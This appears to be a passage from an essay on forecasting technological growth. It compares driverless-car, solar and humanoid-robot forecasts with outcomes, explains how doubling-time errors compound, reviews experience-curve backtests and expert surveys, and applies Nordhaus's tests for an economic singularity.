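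Ridership grew quickly once the cars were good enough. Waymo gave 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, and the number doubled about every seven months from then on. At that rate, Waymo would reach a million rides a day around mid-2028, six years later than forecast.

The delay in driverless cars came mostly from rare failures. A car that needs human help once every 1,000 miles can carry journalists around a city for weeks without a problem. But American drivers have a police-recorded crash only about once every 500,000 miles, and getting from 1,000 to 500,000 takes nine doublings. That takes nine years if engineers double the distance every year, and more than thirteen if each doubling takes 18 months. Many failures wouldn't cause a crash, so the real gap is smaller, but a demonstration provides almost no evidence of its size.

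Proving that a car is safe takes a long time too. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years. Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so evidence about them comes sooner. Waymo reports about 90 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

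Companies also needed permission to operate, and one bad crash could delay them for years. In California, one agency decides whether a car may drive itself and another decides whether it may carry paying passengers. In August 2023 the second agency let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides across San Francisco at any hour. That October, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her and dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and the company never resumed its driverless service.

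### Solar panels

In the 2002 to 2010 editions of its yearly *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, projected that the world would add 1 to 5 gigawatts of solar power in 2015. The world added 50, according to Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), published by the campaign group Greenpeace.

The agency kept underestimating solar power's growth after it had become a large industry. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) describes the agency's main scenario from that year, in which yearly additions declined to 90 gigawatts by 2035. The world added about 698 gigawatts in 2025, according to the *Fact Sheet* (2026) from IEA PVPS, a research programme linked to the agency, though about 90 of those gigawatts are experts' estimates. The industry association SolarPower Europe counts 664, and PV Tech's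 *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* gives the agency's own figure as just over 600. All three figures are more than six times what the agency had projected for 2035.

Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the IEA repeated its error. Each year it raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then assumed that additions would stay about level. If the world adds 100 gigawatts this year and additions stay constant, it installs another 700 over the next seven years. If additions instead grow by 30 per cent a year, close to the average from 2015 to 2025, it installs almost 2,300 over the same period, including about 630 in the final year.

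The IEA built its main scenario on policies that governments had adopted or announced, which helps explain the level additions. Subsidy programmes have budgets and end dates, so a model that counts only existing programmes has nothing to drive growth after they expire. The agency also says that its scenarios aren't forecasts. But the main scenario leaves out the feedback loop between price and demand, in which subsidies paid for factories, the factories made panels cheaper, and cheaper panels sold in countries with smaller subsidies or none.

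Like the IEA, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie underestimated solar growth. In 2019 it expected yearly additions to level off at 120 to 125 gigawatts through 2024, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. The industry passed that level in 2020 and added about 600 gigawatts in 2024.

Yet the IEA's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, according to a peer-reviewed study of every IEA outlook from 1993 to 2022, summarised in pv magazine. This fits the way errors in growth rates compound. Energy demand grows slowly, so a forecaster who expects growth of 1 per cent a year when the true rate is 2 per cent is only about 10 per cent too low after a decade. The same forecasters, using similar methods, can therefore predict a slow-growing quantity reliably and still be badly wrong about a fast-growing one.

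Extrapolating the growth rate would also have failed. Solar additions grew by 93 per cent in 2023, 28 per cent in 2024 and 16 per cent in 2025, according to pv magazine. Two more years of 93 per cent growth would have brought additions to about 1,750 gigawatts in 2025, more than two and a half times the actual 664. SolarPower Europe's *Global Solar Market hits new record of 664 GW installation in 2025* forecasts a fall to 612 gigawatts in 2026, the first in over twenty years, mostly because China changed its policies. pv Europe's *Global solar installations hit record 664 GW* gives the industry's forecast for 2030 as 864 gigawatts, whereas growth of 30 per cent a year would bring additions to almost 2,500. The lower figure is more plausible because grids now have trouble absorbing solar power at midday, but installations have exceeded such forecasts for twenty years.

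### Humanoid robots

In January 2025 Musk told investors that Tesla planned to build about 10,000 Optimus humanoids that year and would probably manage several thousand. He expected thousands to be working in Tesla's factories by December. On 22 July 2026 Tesla was still installing its first dedicated production line and had not reported making any robots on it, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). Outside estimates suggest that Tesla had built a few hundred earlier versions by other means. Musk now calls Optimus the hardest product Tesla has tried to mass-produce, because it has no existing supply chain.

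Tesla's failure is weak evidence about the industry as a whole. Estimates of worldwide humanoid shipments in 2025 range from 13,000 to 18,000. Bank of America, which gives the highest estimate, counted only 2,500 in 2024. China's Unitree alone shipped more than 5,500 in 2025, but over 70 per cent of those went to universities and other research customers, and only about 9 per cent, or roughly 500 robots, went to industrial work. A shipment forecast could therefore prove correct even if few of the robots work in factories.

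Goldman Sachs predicted in January 2024 that companies would ship 1.4 million humanoids a year by 2035, four times its previous forecast. Shipments were about 15,000 in 2025 and would have to double every 18 months to reach that level. If they kept doubling every six months, as Epoch found they did from 2022 to 2025, they would pass 1.4 million around 2028 or 2029. At the slower pace, shipments quadruple in three years, so Goldman's fourfold revision moves the date by only that much.

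Forecasts in dollars are harder to compare because banks count different things. Goldman's $38 billion for 2035 covers the robots themselves, while Morgan Stanley's $5 trillion for 2050 includes suppliers and services. Todorova (2026), writing for Barclays, expects growth from $2–3 billion to as much as $200 billion within a decade. These totals depend as much on the price of each robot as on the number sold. Interesting Engineering says Goldman's forecast implies a price near $100,000 per robot, but $38 billion divided by 1.4 million robots is about $27,000 each. The same number of robots would cost $126 billion at $90,000 each, the price of UBTECH's full-size humanoids in early 2026.

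The State of AI report's sceptical forecast for humanoids was also wrong. It predicted that investment would tail off as companies struggled to find customers, but investment doubled to roughly $3 billion in 2025. State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* notes that it is still unclear whether companies will find those customers. Investors can keep a feedback loop going for years before anyone knows whether the product works, as they have with data centres.

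### How small errors grow

If a quantity doubles every T years, and growth starts d years late, then after t years it has grown by a factor of

2^((t − d)/T)

Over ten years this gives:

| Doubling time | Growth if it starts on time | Growth if it starts three years late |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1,024-fold | 128-fold |
| 2 years | 32-fold | 11-fold |
| 3 years | 10-fold | 5-fold |

Doubling every year and doubling every three years would both count as very fast growth for an industry, but after ten years the results differ a hundredfold. A three-year delay cuts the result to an eighth when the doubling time is one year, but only to half when it is three years.

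Forecasts for humanoids show the same effect. Interesting Engineering cites a collection of eight forecasts with yearly growth rates from 17.5 to 69.7 per cent. Over ten years, the lowest rate gives fivefold growth and the highest almost 200-fold.

An error in the starting number does much less harm than an error in the doubling time, which makes the forecast worse every year. Someone who thinks the world made 30,000 humanoids in 2025 when it made 15,000 will forecast twice too many for every later year, and will expect each production level one doubling time too early.

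Averaging doubling times can also mislead. Suppose a forecaster thinks that doubling times of one and three years are equally likely. Over ten years, these give 1,024-fold and about 10-fold growth, which average to 517-fold. Using the average doubling time of two years gives only 32-fold growth. That is reasonable as a middle guess but far too low as an expected value, which someone deciding how many power stations to build might need.

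When growth is fast, dates are easier to forecast accurately than quantities. If a quantity doubles every year, a forecast that is eight times too high is only three years early. Measured in years, many driverless-car predictions were less absurd than they looked in 2021. However, a three-year delay can bankrupt a company that has borrowed to build a factory.

### Testing experience curves on the past

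A forecaster can rely on regularities in past data instead of judging each technology separately. Researchers test these regularities by picking a past date, making a forecast from the data available then, and comparing it with what happened.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six formulas for predicting costs, using between 10 and 39 years of data on each of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. The experience curve did best, followed closely by a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year.

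Errors grew with the length of the forecast. Nagy and colleagues measure error by the logarithm of the ratio between forecast and actual cost, and find that the square root of this error rises by about 0.025 for each additional year forecast. Using data up to 2009, they expected electricity from rooftop solar panels to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two either way, and 2 cents in 2030, with a typical error of about a factor of five.

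Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, explain why errors grow this way. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a trend, which means that each year's surprise shifts all later costs. If a forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes and looks τ (tau) years ahead, the variance of the error, in the simplest version, is

K² · (τ + τ²/m)

where K measures how much a typical year departs from the trend. The first term is the accumulation of surprises. The second comes from misjudging the trend, and grows faster because the mistake repeats every year. With only five yearly changes to go on, the typical error is about nine times as large at twenty years as at one.

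In more than 6,000 test forecasts, the errors grew with time much as this formula implies, but they were larger overall because good and bad years tend to cluster. Farmer and Lafond corrected for this and forecast the price of solar panels, starting from 82 cents per watt in 2013. Their numbers imply a middle estimate of about 15 cents in 2030 and a 95 per cent range of roughly 2 cents to $1.20. Panels already sold for around 10 cents in 2024, well below the middle estimate but inside the range.

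That is a good record for such a simple method, but the choice of technologies makes it look better than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known which ones to drop. They also found that the fastest-improving technologies had the largest surprises, so forecasts for chips or robots are likely to be less reliable.

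### Why an experience curve gives no dates

An experience curve links cost to the total number of units made, so the date at which cost reaches a given level depends on how fast production grows. If cost falls 20 per cent with each doubling of that total, it halves in about three years when the total doubles annually and in about nine when it doubles every three years. Todd's estimate of a $10,700 humanoid after ten doublings could therefore apply to the mid-2030s or the mid-2050s.

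Tests of the experience curve usually set this problem aside. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested it on 51 products, assuming that the forecaster already knew future production. In a real forecast, production is often the harder thing to predict, as the IEA's record on solar power shows.

The data also can't easily show what causes what. Companies may learn to make panels more cheaply by making more of them, but cheaper panels also sell in larger numbers, and either effect would produce the same curve. The problem is worse when production grows by the same percentage every year, because cumulative production then rises steadily with time, and a cost that falls simply with time looks exactly like one that falls with experience.

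Production data from the Second World War help separate the effect of experience on costs from that of progress over time, because armies ordered weapons to win battles and not because prices had dropped. Using these data in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) attribute roughly half of the fall in costs to experience and half to progress over time.

If the same split holds for robots, faster production would lower costs by less than the experience curve suggests. A $100,000 humanoid whose cost falls by 20 per cent a year while production doubles annually would cost $10,700 after ten years. If manufacturers completed the same ten doublings in two and a half years, the cost on the experience curve would still be $10,700. But if half of the decline depends on time, the robot would cost about $25,000, because only a quarter of the time would have passed.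 This weakens Forethought's case for accelerating growth, which depends on costs falling just as much per doubling when doublings happen much faster. AI might speed up the part of progress that now comes with time, but that can't be tested with wartime data.

### Asking experts

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of AI experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. The median expert expected driverless cars to provide about 20 per cent of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, up from well under 1 per cent at the end of 2024. To reach that level, their share would have to double about once a year. Waymo has recently grown faster than that, but the growth would have to continue through many more cities and winters.

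Most of the panel's median forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies predict, but the medians don't show how much the answers vary. Murphy and colleagues find that about half of this variation comes from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

The wording of a survey question also affects what its results mean. The panel's best-known result was that experts gave a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the survey had asked what share of the panel would later choose "rapid" as the best description of the world. An average answer of 23 per cent could mean that everyone expected about a quarter of the panel to choose it, in which case "rapid" progress might have almost no chance of being the majority view. It could also mean that everyone saw a 23 per cent chance of the whole panel choosing it. The institute changed the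 wording of its report after readers pointed this out, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

Other surveys on robots are too vague to check. In a study by the engineering association IEEE, 77 per cent of technology leaders agreed that humanoids could bring some fun to the workplace at first and would eventually seem like ordinary co-workers, according to The Robot Report. That prediction has no date and no definition to test it against. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) gives no date either, but it lists factors that will affect the pace of progress, including good training data and how well developers combine AI models with simulation and knowledge of the physical world.

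Experts have also made large forecasting errors. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three. Many of those forecasters worked in or near the nuclear industry, just as many robotics forecasters now work in or near the robotics industry.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

An alternative to forecasting a date is to test whether an economy already shows signs of explosive growth. Nordhaus (2015) proposed seven such tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* He defines a singularity as economic growth above 20 per cent a year, a much lower threshold than the infinite growth in the models discussed earlier.

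The tests come from a model in which computers and software improve every year. If σ, the elasticity of substitution, is below 1, weak links hold back growth, as in Jones and Tonetti's model. If it is above 1, businesses replace other inputs with ever cheaper information technology, which makes up a growing share of the economy, and growth accelerates. In one simulation with σ = 1.25, growth passes 20 per cent a year at about the time capital owners' share of national income reaches 80 per cent.

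Nordhaus checked American data up to about 2014 for signs of this:

| Expected sign | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts to industries with fast productivity growth | No such shift | Negative |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It slowed slightly | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | The decline slowed from 1.5% a year in the 1990s to 0.5% | Negative |
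| Capital grows much faster than output | It grew slightly more slowly | Negative |
| Information technology becomes a larger share of capital | Up, mainly because of software and research | Positive |
| Wages grow faster | Growth fell from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% | Negative |

For the two positive tests, he extended the trends and found that the economy would reach the threshold in around 2100 or later.

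More recent figures change the conclusion only slightly. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, workers' share of output in American business outside farming fell to 53.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since 1947. If the remaining share, about 46 per cent, grew by half a percentage point a year, it would still not reach 80 per cent until the 2090s. Labour productivity has grown by around 2 per cent a year since 2019, faster than in the decade before but slower than in the computer boom of 1995 to 2004.

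Information technology's share of capital is the test most likely to change soon. Information-processing equipment made up only 3.7 per cent of private capital in 2012, less than in 1990. The four big cloud companies' planned spending for 2026 equals about 1 per cent of all private capital in the United States, including homes. Part of that money goes abroad or into buildings, and chips wear out quickly, but a few years of such spending could still raise the share noticeably. A rising share wouldn't prove that the investment pays off, since a bubble would raise it too.

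Nordhaus's dates assume that capital's share will keep rising at its recent pace for 85 years, and solar forecasts also went wrong by extending a trend in a straight line. A feedback loop that had only just begun would barely affect that pace. He also tests for only one route, in which technology improves at a constant rate and slowly takes over the economy. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth in his simulation accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. If AI took over research, the rate of innovation would change first, inside a few companies too small to move national averages. In Binder's transition, national statistics could look fairly ordinary for two or three years even after machines could do every job. The negative results are therefore good evidence that explosive growth had not begun by 2014, but weak evidence about the 2030s.
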